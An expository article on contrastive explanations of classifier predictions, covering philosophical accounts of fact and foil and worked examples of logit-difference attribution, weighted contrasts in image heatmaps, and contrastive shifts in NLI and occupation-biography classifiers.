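# Contrastive explanations of model predictions: how the choice of foil changes which features get the credit

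## What a contrastive explanation is

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". Philosophers have written about such questions since the 1970s, and more recently machine learning researchers have used the idea to explain model outputs, such as why a program labelled a news story "business" rather than "technology". The output the model gave ("business") is the *fact*, and the alternative it is compared with ("technology") is the *foil*. Changing the foil can change which parts of the input explain the output, even when the model, input and output stay the same.

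### Classifiers and feature attribution

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its developers usually train it on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels, rather than writing the sorting rules themselves. For each input, the classifier computes a raw score for each class, the *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It does this by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a news classifier gives a story a logit of 4 for business, 3 for technology and 0 for sport. The probabilities are about 72, 27 and 1 per cent, and the program outputs "business". The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. Language models work in much the same way, except that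 the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

A *feature attribution* gives each feature of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a number for how much it contributed to an output. Gradient-based methods compute how fast the output would change under a tiny change to each feature. Erasure-based methods delete or mask a feature and record how much the output changes. Shapley-value methods, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings, average the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added.

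Anyone using one of these methods has to choose which output to explain, such as the business logit alone or the gap between the business and technology logits. If the word "company" raises both logits by the same amount, it gets a good deal of credit for the business logit but none for the gap.

### Fact, foil and the Difference Condition

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give an everyday example. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a fine explanation if the alternative was to drink nothing. It fails if the alternative was tea, since tea would also have quenched his thirst. "Because he hates tea" explains why he chose water over tea, but not why he drank anything. Thirst was a cause of the drinking in either case, but whether it explains the drinking depends on the foil.

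The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the best-known rule for separating explanatory causes from other causes, the Difference Condition, in 1990. Under this rule, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to name a cause of P that has no "corresponding event" among the things that led up to not-Q. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) bases a formal model on this condition.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a medical example. Smith has paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, because it is a cause of Smith's paresis and Jones's history contains no matching event. If both men had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it does not explain why he fell ill and Jones did not, because Jones's history contains the matching event.

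David Lewis made a similar proposal earlier, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), where he held that one should cite causes of P that would not have been causes of Q if Q had happened instead. In his example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains doesn't explain the choice, because it would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain the choice. The Difference Condition correctly excludes the Monash invitation in this case, because the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, also occurred.

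Lipton acknowledged that the condition doesn't define "corresponding" and gives no rule for cases with several differences, some of which have opposing effects. Such cases are normal in a classifier. Most words in a news story lend some support to both business and technology, in unequal amounts, so an explanation has to compare degrees of support rather than presence and absence. The natural way to do this is to subtract a word's support for one class from its support for the other, which removes the support it gives to both equally.

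Germund Hesslow had reached a similar view in the 1980s, by way of comparison between objects. What needs explaining, for Hesslow, is a difference between some object *a* and a reference class *R* with regard to a property *E*. As Miller sets out the formal version, a cause *C* is an adequate explanation when two conditions hold:

1. if *C* had held for the members of *R*, they would have had *E* as well;
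2. if *C* had not held for *a*, then *a* would not have had *E*.

Suppose we want to explain why a barn burned down. Without oxygen it would not have burned, so oxygen meets condition 2. But barns that don't burn are also full of oxygen, so it fails condition 1. A lit cigarette in the hay meets both. The explanation also depends on which barns we use for comparison. If we compare this barn with ones where someone dropped a lit cigarette into damp hay, the cigarette fails condition 1, and the dryness of the hay explains the fire instead.

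Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to AI researchers. The survey drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, and the first finding it lists as unknown to most people in AI is that explanations are contrastive. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods from a few features. The first six columns below are Miller's; the last, added here, shows what would explain the label "fly" rather than each of the other types.

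| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings | Why "fly" rather than this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 | |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 | number of eyes |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 | no stinger, number of wings |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 | legs, eyes, compound eyes, wings |

No single feature explains the prediction "fly" against every foil. When the foil is a beetle, only the fly's five eyes explain the prediction, because a beetle also has six legs. Neither feature explains why the prediction is "fly" rather than "bee", since a bee has the same number of legs and eyes.

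Miller sees two practical benefits for AI. An explainer can answer a contrastive question fully without knowing every cause of the output, and a user who names a foil shows which part of the model puzzles them. However, people often ask only "why X?", so the system has to guess the foil. Miller also complained that most existing AI work accepted contrastive questions but did not give contrastive answers. A system that gives two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, leaves the user to find the difference.

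### The argument and its critics

Laid out in steps, the case for contrastive explanation runs like this:

1. A why-question has an implied alternative, even when the person asking doesn't state it.
2. A cause that would have favoured the alternative just as much does not answer the question.
3. Therefore the alternative selects which causes count as the explanation, and a new alternative can select different ones.

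Support for step 1 comes mostly from examples of misunderstanding. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells the story of a priest who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that that was where the money was, but the priest had meant "rather than leading a good life". Hilton (1991) concludes that we should study questions and answers in pairs, because the same words can carry different contrasts. For step 2, Miller gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since it was a reason to do that too.

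Critics mainly attack step 1. Someone can ask why a sample of copper burned green without having red, or any other colour, in mind. A defender may add "rather than not burning green", but the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben called that kind of addition "a tedious pleonasm". He seems right, because a foil that covers every other possibility doesn't select some factors over others. Gijsbers accepts that questions without a specific foil make sense, but argues that a full answer would include every factor that could have made the difference. That amounts to all the contrastive explanations added together, which nobody ever has. On this view a contrastive explanation is part of a full one, and the dispute over which deserves the name "explanation" is only about terminology. This view seems right. It is reasonable to ask "Why this class?" of a classifier, but a few highlighted words can't be the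 whole answer, and something must have determined which words were selected.

Another critic, Dennis Temple, argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which one answers by explaining both P and the absence of Q. If so, the contrastive question should never be easier to answer than "why P?", but it often is. In an example of Lipton's that Gijsbers discusses, a taste for contemporary plays explains why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. In a case Gijsbers adds, a man sticking a knife into his hand says that holding his hand in a fire would hurt more. This explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

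These examples don't refute Christopher Hitchcock's version of the non-contrastive view, in which we assume that one of the two alternatives happened and explain why it was this one. The same approach works for a classifier. If we assume that the news story above is either business or technology, we exclude sport, and the 72 and 27 per cent become 73 and 27 per cent.

The remaining dispute is over whether fact and foil must exclude each other. "Rather than" suggests that they must, yet Smith and Jones could both have had paresis. Lipton replies that we want to compare Smith ill with Smith well. Since nobody can observe the second, we use Jones as a stand-in because he is similar, and hold fixed whatever the two men have in common. Gijsbers thinks the two sorts of contrast are very different and sets the Smith and Jones sort aside. Miller, following Petri Ylikoski, keeps both and names them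 separately. A "counterfactual question" asks "why P rather than Q?", where Q is imaginary. A "bi-factual question" asks "why P here but Q there?", where both happened. The distinction is useful for classifiers because two classes compete for the same input, whereas two inputs can easily receive the same label.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Writers on machine learning use "contrastive" for at least three different comparisons. To illustrate them, suppose the same arthropod program has labelled an image "spider".

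One type of contrastive explanation compares the program's output with an output it rejected, which is the foil in the strict sense. The image stays the same, and the explanation identifies which of its features favour the score for "spider" over the score for "beetle". The eight legs are one such feature.

Someone might instead want to know what would have to be different about the animal for the program to output "beetle". Answering this requires a *comparison input*, which is either a changed version of the image or another real image, to set beside the original. If it is close to the original and gets a different output, it is a *counterfactual*. Removing two legs may not produce a counterfactual, because an arthropod with six legs, eight eyes and no wings still isn't much like a beetle. So the leg count can help explain why the program output "spider" rather than "beetle" even if no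 change to the legs alone would alter the label. Miller warns that some authors call the foil "the counterfactual", which makes it easy to confuse a different outcome with a different cause.

Lipton described the ideal experiment as the comparison of an instance with itself. This is impossible for Smith but easy for a classifier, which can be run again with one feature changed. Comparisons with other real cases are also useful. Miller cites a study of AI-assisted diagnosis in intensive care in which some clinicians asked to see past patients who had presented similarly but did not necessarily have the same diagnosis.

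The third comparison is easy to miss because the finished attribution doesn't show it. To work out how much the eight legs contributed, a method has to define what it means for that feature to be absent, which could be having no legs or having an average number. The average over Miller's four types is 6.5, so the spider has 1.5 more legs than that reference, but eight more than a reference of zero. This *reference input* is part of the method, and the attribution measures how the features of this image moved the score away from the score for the reference. Jacovi and Goldberg make the point about LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input. LIME compares the input with those copies taken together, and for text many of them may not be natural language. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a foil as well, but it is clearer to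 keep that word for outputs.

These comparisons can occur together. An attribution for the gap between the "spider" and "beetle" scores uses a foil and, in most methods, a reference input. A search for the smallest change that would make the program output "beetle" uses a foil and a comparison input. Saying only that "the legs explain the label" therefore doesn't specify which other label is meant or what number of legs is being compared with eight.

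## Comparing two outputs: explaining a difference between scores

A feature attribution becomes contrastive when it explains the *logit difference*, the fact's logit minus the foil's, instead of the fact's logit alone. The model and the input stay the same, and the rest of the method usually does too.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, studied classifiers that sort short biographies by medical occupation, and considered questions such as why someone is a dentist rather than a surgeon. A much simpler classifier is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it has a third class, accountant, and computes each logit by adding up fixed contributions from three words in the biography:

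| Word | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Dentist minus accountant | Dentist minus surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| surgery | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| teeth | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The probabilities are about 73 per cent for dentist, 27 per cent for surgeon and 0.2 per cent for accountant, so the output is "dentist".

The last two columns show each word's credit for this prediction under two different foils. When the foil is accountant, all three words support dentist. When the foil is surgeon, "medical" gets no credit because it adds 2 to both logits, and "surgery" counts against dentist because it adds 1 to dentist but 3 to surgeon. Only "teeth" keeps its credit. In each column, the credits add up to the difference between the two logits.

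The credits for the dentist logit alone are the same as those against accountant, because no word in this biography supports accountant, which leaves nothing to subtract. Someone who saw only those credits would wrongly conclude that "surgery" helped the classifier choose dentist. Deleting the word raises the probability of dentist from 73 to 95 per cent, since nearly all the competition comes from surgeon.

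The logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A gap of 1 means that dentist is e (about 2.7) times as probable as surgeon, whatever the logit for accountant. But a contrastive credit doesn't show which of the two logits a word changed. A word that lowered the surgeon logit by 3 and left the dentist logit unchanged would get the same credit as "teeth". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap a language model's internal activations between two inputs, prefers the logit difference to other measures but advises checking each logit separately. Damage to the model can lower the foil's score, which then looks like support for the fact.

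### Contrastive versions of three methods

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives contrastive versions of three standard attribution methods. It defines and tests them for language models, where the fact and foil are two possible next tokens, but the formulas work for any classifier. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. In the table below, x is the embedding of the word being scored, z is a logit, z′ is the logit after replacing x with zeros, ∇ is the gradient with respect to x, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in a list.

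| Method | Score for the fact alone | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇z(fact)‖ | ‖∇[z(fact) − z(foil)]‖ |
| Gradient × input | ∇z(fact) · x | ∇[z(fact) − z(foil)] · x |
| Input erasure | z(fact) − z′(fact) | [z(fact) − z′(fact)] − [z(foil) − z′(foil)] |

Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products, so the result can be positive or negative. Input erasure needs an extra run of the model for every word.

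In the three-word classifier, we can represent each word as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The gradient of the dentist logit with respect to "surgery" is then 1, and erasing the word lowers the logit from 6 to 5, so gradient × input and erasure both give a credit of 1. Both give 3 for the surgeon logit, so the contrastive credit is −2 by either method. In a real network the two methods often disagree, because the effect of one word depends on the others. But each method's contrastive score is still its attribution for the fact minus its attribution for the foil, because both methods are linear in the output they explain. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and the same is true of the change after an erasure. Shapley values also have this property.

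One can therefore compute each class's list of credits once and subtract to get the answer for any foil. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Successive layers of a transformer add amounts that sum to a token's logit, and the method traces each amount back to the input words. In the paper's example, the next token is "time" and one of the earlier words is "upon". Two intermediate representations add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Repeating the calculation for a foil and subtracting the result gives the contrastive credit.

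Subtracting one output's score from the other's fails for gradient norm, because absolute values are not linear. Suppose the embedding of "surgery" is (1, 1), and the gradient is (2, −1) for the dentist logit and (1, 2) for the surgeon logit. Gradient × input gives 1 and 3, as before. Both gradient norms are 3, so their difference is 0. But the gradient of the logit difference is (1, −3), whose norm is 4. The contrastive gradient norm therefore correctly marks "surgery" as important to the choice, but it can't show that the word favours surgeon, because a norm is never negative. Yin and Neubig left gradient norm out of their user study partly for this reason.

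A norm can also give credit to a word that doesn't affect the difference between the two logits. Suppose "medical" has the embedding (1, 1) and its gradients are (3, −1) for dentist and (1, 1) for surgeon. The word then adds 2 to each logit. The gradient of the difference is (2, −2), so contrastive gradient × input gives 0 but contrastive gradient norm gives 4.

Many image methods have a similar problem because they set negative values to zero before displaying a heatmap. If a patch contributes −1 to the fact and −4 to the foil, it favours the fact by 3, yet both heatmaps show 0 there. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Finer-CAM* that taking the difference before setting negative values to zero gave cleaner results than subtracting one finished heatmap from another, which produced noise.

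### What a single logit leaves open

Since probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, we can add the same amount to a word's contribution to every class without changing the probabilities. If "medical" contributed (7, 7, 5) instead of (2, 2, 0), the classifier would give every biography the same probabilities, but "medical" would be the most important word for the dentist logit. If it contributed (−1, −1, −3), it would seem to count against dentist. Its contrastive credits, 2 against accountant and 0 against surgeon, are the same in all three versions.

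*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, pointed out that an input with equal weight for every class has no effect on the probabilities. It proposed subtracting the average weight over all classes from each class's weight. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed more generally that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in practice by altering a network so that its logit-based heatmaps change but its probability-based heatmaps do not.

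Logit differences don't have this freedom. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, proved this for a type of heatmap whose values add up to the logit. They also proved that the differences determine the fact's probability. To compute it, we subtract each class's logit from the fact's logit (giving 0 for the fact itself), raise e to minus each difference, add up the results and divide 1 by the total. For the biography this is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁶), or 73 per cent. We can't infer anything about the probability from the dentist logit of 6 alone.

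"Meaningless" is probably too strong for ordinary trained models. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that logit gradients often look sensible because each logit partly tracks how typical the input is of that class. In their experiments on image classifiers, training the logits to track this more closely made the gradients more informative, and weakening the link made them less so. If they are right, an explanation of the dentist logit picks out what makes the text typical of a dentist's biography, which may be worth knowing but doesn't explain why the classifier chose dentist over surgeon.

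The usual way of training a classifier also limits how far the logits can rise or fall together. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the derivative of the training error with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the last layer's weights over the classes, which usually starts close to zero. With two classes, the two sets of weights are therefore nearly equal and opposite, and the attribution for one logit is about half the contrastive attribution. This may be why Eberle and colleagues found contrastive and ordinary explanations almost identical in two-class tasks.

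With three or more classes, subtracting a word's average contribution across the classes can still leave it with credit for a class that it doesn't help separate from the foil. After the subtraction, "medical" contributes (0.67, 0.67, −1.33), so it still gets credit for the dentist logit, although it does nothing to separate dentist from surgeon.

### The unstated foil in a probability

Another way to avoid the arbitrary shift is to explain the fact's probability instead of its logit. The result is a contrastive explanation in which nobody has named the foil. The derivation is easiest for the logarithm of the probability, and Σ below means a sum over all classes c:

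1. By definition, log p(fact) = z(fact) − log Σ exp z(c).
2. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. So ∇log p(fact) = ∇z(fact) − Σ p(c) ∇z(c).
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇z(fact) is the same as Σ p(c) ∇z(fact). Putting this into step 2 gives ∇log p(fact) = Σ p(c) ∇[z(fact) − z(c)].

The term for the fact is zero, which leaves a sum over the other classes of each class's probability times the gradient of the logit difference between the fact and that class. *ECSEL* (2026) states step 2 in words: a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit is greater than the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the logits. The word "surgery" adds 1 to the dentist logit, but the weighted average of its effects is about 1.5, so it lowers the probability of dentist.

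Applied to the whole biography, the formula gives:

| Word | Surgeon's share (0.268 × credit) | Accountant's share (0.002 × credit) | Credit for log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| surgery | −0.537 | 0.002 | −0.535 |
| teeth | 0.805 | 0.005 | 0.811 |

Surgeon has about 99 per cent of the weight. Dividing the last column by the combined probability of surgeon and accountant (0.27) gives 0.01, −1.98 and 3.00, which are almost exactly the credits against surgeon. An explanation of the probability of dentist therefore mostly explains why the output is dentist rather than surgeon. It would mislead someone who wanted to know why the output wasn't accountant, because "surgery" favours dentist over accountant but gets a negative credit.

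With only two classes, the sum has a single term: ∇log p(fact) = p(foil) × ∇[z(fact) − z(foil)]. This is the contrastive gradient multiplied by p(foil), which is the same for every feature, so the words' relative importance doesn't change. If we drop accountant from the example, the credits are 0, −0.54 and 0.81, which are in the same proportions as 0, −2 and 3. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, reach the same conclusion from the formula for the probability. With two classes, it simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^−d), which depends only on the logit difference d.

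The multiplier does matter when we compare different inputs, because it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the biography mentioned teeth three times instead of once, the dentist logit would be 12 and the probability 99.9 per cent. Each mention's credit for the log-probability would fall from 0.81 to about 0.003, although each would still add 3 to the gap between dentist and surgeon. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the second DeepLIFT paper, recommends explaining logits for this kind of reason. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but they make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is confident. Explaining a logit difference avoids both the vanishing gradient and the arbitrary shift, but it requires choosing a foil.

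### Image classifiers and the weighted contrast

Researchers working on image models ran into the same problem when heatmaps for different classes came out alike. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* traces a class's score back through the network to the pixels. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), this method gave almost the same heatmap for "zebra" and "African elephant" on a picture containing both animals, highlighting both each time. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when explaining the "zebra" score.

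Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, give a harder case with only one animal. Their classifier gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a 73 per cent probability of being a northern fulmar and a 22 per cent probability of being an albatross. They used GradCAM, which builds a heatmap from the gradients of a class's logit at a late layer of the network. It highlighted the bird for both species, so the heatmaps did not help explain the mistake.

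Their remedy, the *weighted contrast*, starts from an existing attribution for the fact and subtracts a weighted average of the attributions for all the other classes. The weights are the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. In the biography example, surgeon's weight is 0.268 / 0.270, or 99.3 per cent. For gradients, the weighted contrast equals the log-probability gradient from the last section divided by the total probability of the other classes, so the two differ only in scale. Wang and Wang proved the equivalence for gradient methods and extended it to several related ones, including GradCAM without its final step of removing negative values. One can therefore run the existing method on the probability instead of the logit, without computing an attribution for each class. In their tests, altering the regions picked out by the weighted version changed the class probabilities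 more than altering those picked out by the ordinary version.

They compared it with two simpler schemes. The *mean contrast* subtracts the plain average of the other classes, and the *max contrast* subtracts only the highest-scoring one. Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, subtracts an adjustable fraction of a similar class's logit, 60 per cent by default. Applied to the biography, with surgeon as the similar class, these schemes give:

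| What we subtract from the dentist logit | medical | surgery | teeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| mean of surgeon and accountant | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| surgeon only (max contrast) | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| probability-weighted average | 0.01 | −1.98 | 3 |
| 60 per cent of surgeon | 0.8 | −0.8 | 3 |

Wang and Wang found that the mean contrast gave almost the same heatmaps as ordinary GradCAM on 200 bird species, which they attributed to the neutralising effect of averaging over so many classes. The training argument above leads to the same result, because subtracting an average that is already close to zero changes very little. Piland and colleagues also found that their mean version matched GradCAM on ordinary models. They recommend it mainly as a defence against models trained to produce misleading heatmaps without losing accuracy.

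The max contrast gives exactly opposite heatmaps for the two most probable classes and ignores the third. For one photograph, the classifier gave probabilities of 48 per cent for groove-billed ani, 25 per cent for fish crow and 18 per cent for shiny cowbird. Only the weighted contrast showed that the bird's head supported both ani and cowbird, but cowbird more strongly. In an explanation of "ani", the runner-up, fish crow, has only about 49 per cent of the weight, and cowbird has 35 per cent. So the unstated foil in a probability is close to a single class only when the runner-up is well ahead of the remaining classes.

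Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments and got similar numbers, although they had to correct an equation and their heatmaps looked different. They also applied the method successfully to vision transformers. It worked less well with FullGrad, which takes absolute values. They had to remove that step to make FullGrad linear, and then rescale the resulting heatmaps because they were entirely negative.

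Later methods let the user set the comparison more directly. Zhang and colleagues tried Finer-CAM on an image of a bird with a yellow neck and chest. Ordinary GradCAM highlighted the neck and chest. Three similar species also have yellow on their bodies, and with each of them in turn as the foil, Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head and the back instead. The method needs no picture of the other species because the classifier already computes a logit for each.

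*CASE* (2025) removes shared evidence in another way. It averages the gradients for the classes that the model most often confuses with the fact, then removes the part of the fact's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. If we apply this to the three words with surgeon as the only confusable class, the credits are 0.92, −0.62 and 3. These numbers don't divide up the logit difference, because "medical" keeps almost half of its original credit although it supports both occupations equally.

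Wang and Wang also complained that researchers and popular software tools often fail to distinguish explanations of logits from explanations of probabilities. They thought logits were better for locating an object and probabilities better for separating classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the same lack of clarity and finds that methods related to GradCAM tended to do better on probabilities, while those that add up gradients along a path of inputs did better on logits. Two papers that report results for the same attribution method may therefore have used different foils without mentioning a foil at all.

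## How credit moves when the rejected class changes: evidence from text classifiers

The occupation classifier in the last section used three words, with contributions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. In a trained model, we have to measure how far a feature's credit moves when the foil changes. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did this in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* for two tasks, judging how two sentences are related and inferring someone's occupation from a short biography. In both, they found that some information mattered a great deal against one foil and far less against another.

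### Keeping only what separates two classes

The method works on the last hidden representation, h, which is the list of numbers a network computes from the text just before it computes the logits. Each class has its own list of weights, w. A class's logit is the dot product w · h, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The method then has four steps:

1. Subtract the foil's weights from the fact's weights to get u = w(fact) − w(foil).
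2. The logit difference is now u · h.
3. Split h into a part that points along u, which is (u · h / u · u) × u, and a remainder that is orthogonal to u, meaning that its dot product with u is zero.
4. Keep the part along u and discard the remainder.

If r is the remainder, then u · r = 0, so w(fact) · r = w(foil) · r. The remainder therefore adds the same amount to both logits and doesn't affect which of the two classes scores higher, although it may matter for other classes.

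For a small example, suppose a classifier represents a biography by three numbers, which measure legal vocabulary, support duties and words that mark the person as a woman. This biography has h = (2, 0.5, 1), and the weights are:

| Occupation | Legal vocabulary | Support duties | Female words | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Attorney | 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Nurse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
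| Surgeon | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The classifier predicts "paralegal". When the foil is attorney, u is (0, 1, 2), u · h is 2.5 and u · u is 5, so projecting h onto u gives 0.5 × (0, 1, 2) = (0, 0.5, 1). We discard the legal vocabulary, (2, 0, 0), because it adds 4 to both the paralegal and attorney logits. When the foil is nurse, u is (2, 0, 0), and we keep only the legal vocabulary.

The discarded part can be a combination of features. For example, (0, 2, −1), which means more support duties and fewer female words, is also orthogonal to the first u, because it adds 1 to both the paralegal and the attorney logit. In a real network, a single entry of h seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so the projection alone doesn't show which words or concepts separate the two classes. Finding that out requires removing a word or concept and seeing how the model's output changes.

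### The contrastive shift

Jacovi and colleagues removed either part of the text, such as a phrase, or a concept from the representation, such as gender. They then measured the *contrastive shift*, which is the change in the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. If p is a probability before the removal and q is the probability after it, then:

contrastive shift = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − q(fact) / [q(fact) + q(foil)]

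A positive value means that whatever was removed had favoured the fact over the foil, and a negative value means that it had favoured the foil.

In the example, we can remove gender by setting the third number to zero. The paralegal logit falls from 5.5 to 4.5 and the attorney logit rises from 3 to 4. Paralegal's share falls from 92.4 to 62.2 per cent, so the contrastive shift is 0.302. The same removal gives very different results for the other foils:

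| Foil | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Share before | Share after | Contrastive shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 2.5 | 0.5 | 92.4% | 62.2% | 0.302 |
| Nurse | 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0 |
| Surgeon | 6.5 | 4.5 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.009 |

The shift is zero for nurse because the female words support nurse and paralegal equally. For surgeon, they add 2 to the logit difference, as they do for attorney, but the shift is only about a thirtieth as large. The legal vocabulary already separates a paralegal from a surgeon so well that removing the gender information hardly matters. A small contrastive shift can therefore mean either that a feature doesn't separate the two classes or that other features already separate them well.

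Like a two-class probability, the share depends only on the logit difference. Projecting onto u leaves that difference unchanged, so the contrastive shift is the same whether or not the projection is applied after the removal, and one can compute it from the model's ordinary logits. The projection does change the probabilities of the other classes, sometimes by a lot. In the example, it raises nurse from about 2 per cent to 46 per cent because it discards the legal vocabulary that had lowered nurse's probability. Dividing by the combined probability of fact and foil hides this side effect.

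### Word overlap and negation in sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Models often learn shortcuts for this task. Two well-known ones are predicting "entailment" when the sentences share many words and "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negation.

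To remove such a concept, Jacovi and colleagues used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It trains a simple linear classifier to detect the concept in h, removes the direction that the classifier relied on, and repeats this until a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept. They found the following contrastive shifts:

| Concept removed | Fact | Foil | Contrastive shift |
|---|---|---|---|
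| Word overlap | entailment | neutral | 0.433 |
| Word overlap | entailment | contradiction | 0.006 |
| Negation | contradiction | entailment | 0.195 |
| Negation | contradiction | neutral | 0.051 |

An explanation without a foil might correctly show that word overlap matters for entailment, but it would miss that the model uses overlap almost entirely to tell entailment from neutral, not from contradiction. This makes sense because people usually write contradictions about the same people and things as the premise, but tend to add something new in neutral hypotheses.

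Figures from a newer dataset only partly fit this explanation. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, average word overlap is 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral. Guessing the label from overlap alone, with entailment for the highest overlap and neutral for the lowest, gives an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 54 per cent on the normal version, even after filtering to reduce this shortcut. Neutral does have the least overlap, but contradiction is closer to neutral than to entailment. If the 2021 training data were similar, overlap should have helped at least slightly against contradiction. The value of 0.006 may be so low partly because the model had plenty of other evidence that the sentences didn't conflict, as with the surgeon in the example.

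The overlap shortcut is easy to reproduce. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs built to detect it. Its hypotheses reuse the premise's words but often don't follow from the premise. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, a language model from 2018, got only about 10 per cent of the non-entailed pairs in the word-overlap category right after standard training. HANS doesn't distinguish neutral from contradiction, though, so results on it can't show whether the shortcut favours entailment mainly over neutral.

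The negation shortcut clearly comes from the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction", probably because negating the premise is the easiest way to write a contradiction. An annotator who reads about a boy in a large pool can write that nobody is in a pool. But a phrase that never occurs with entailment or neutral should count against both. The pattern therefore explains why negation favours contradiction, but not why the shift was almost four times as large against entailment as against neutral.

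### Gender in occupational biographies

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a collection of real online biographies covering 28 occupations, which give 756 ordered pairs of fact and foil. Jacovi and colleagues removed gender from the representation and looked for the pairs where it mattered most. The largest contrastive shift was 0.804, with paralegal as the fact and attorney as the foil, and the next largest was 0.225.

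Paralegal's share of the combined probability can't start above 1, so a fall of 0.804 leaves it at about 20 per cent at most. Without the gender information, the classifier would therefore typically have preferred attorney.

Biographies of paralegals and attorneys are both likely to mention law firms, cases and clients, so these words don't help the classifier choose between the two. But most of the paralegals in the collection are women and most of the attorneys are men, so gender is one of the few cues left that separate them. The classifier might use gender just as much to separate paralegals from surgeons, but removing it there would rarely change the outcome.

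An auditor who checked only "paralegal rather than surgeon" could therefore conclude that gender hardly matters, and a developer who wanted that conclusion could choose the foil to produce it. Comparing many foils, as Jacovi and colleagues did, makes it harder to reach that conclusion by mistake or by design.

### Ranking features and ranking foils

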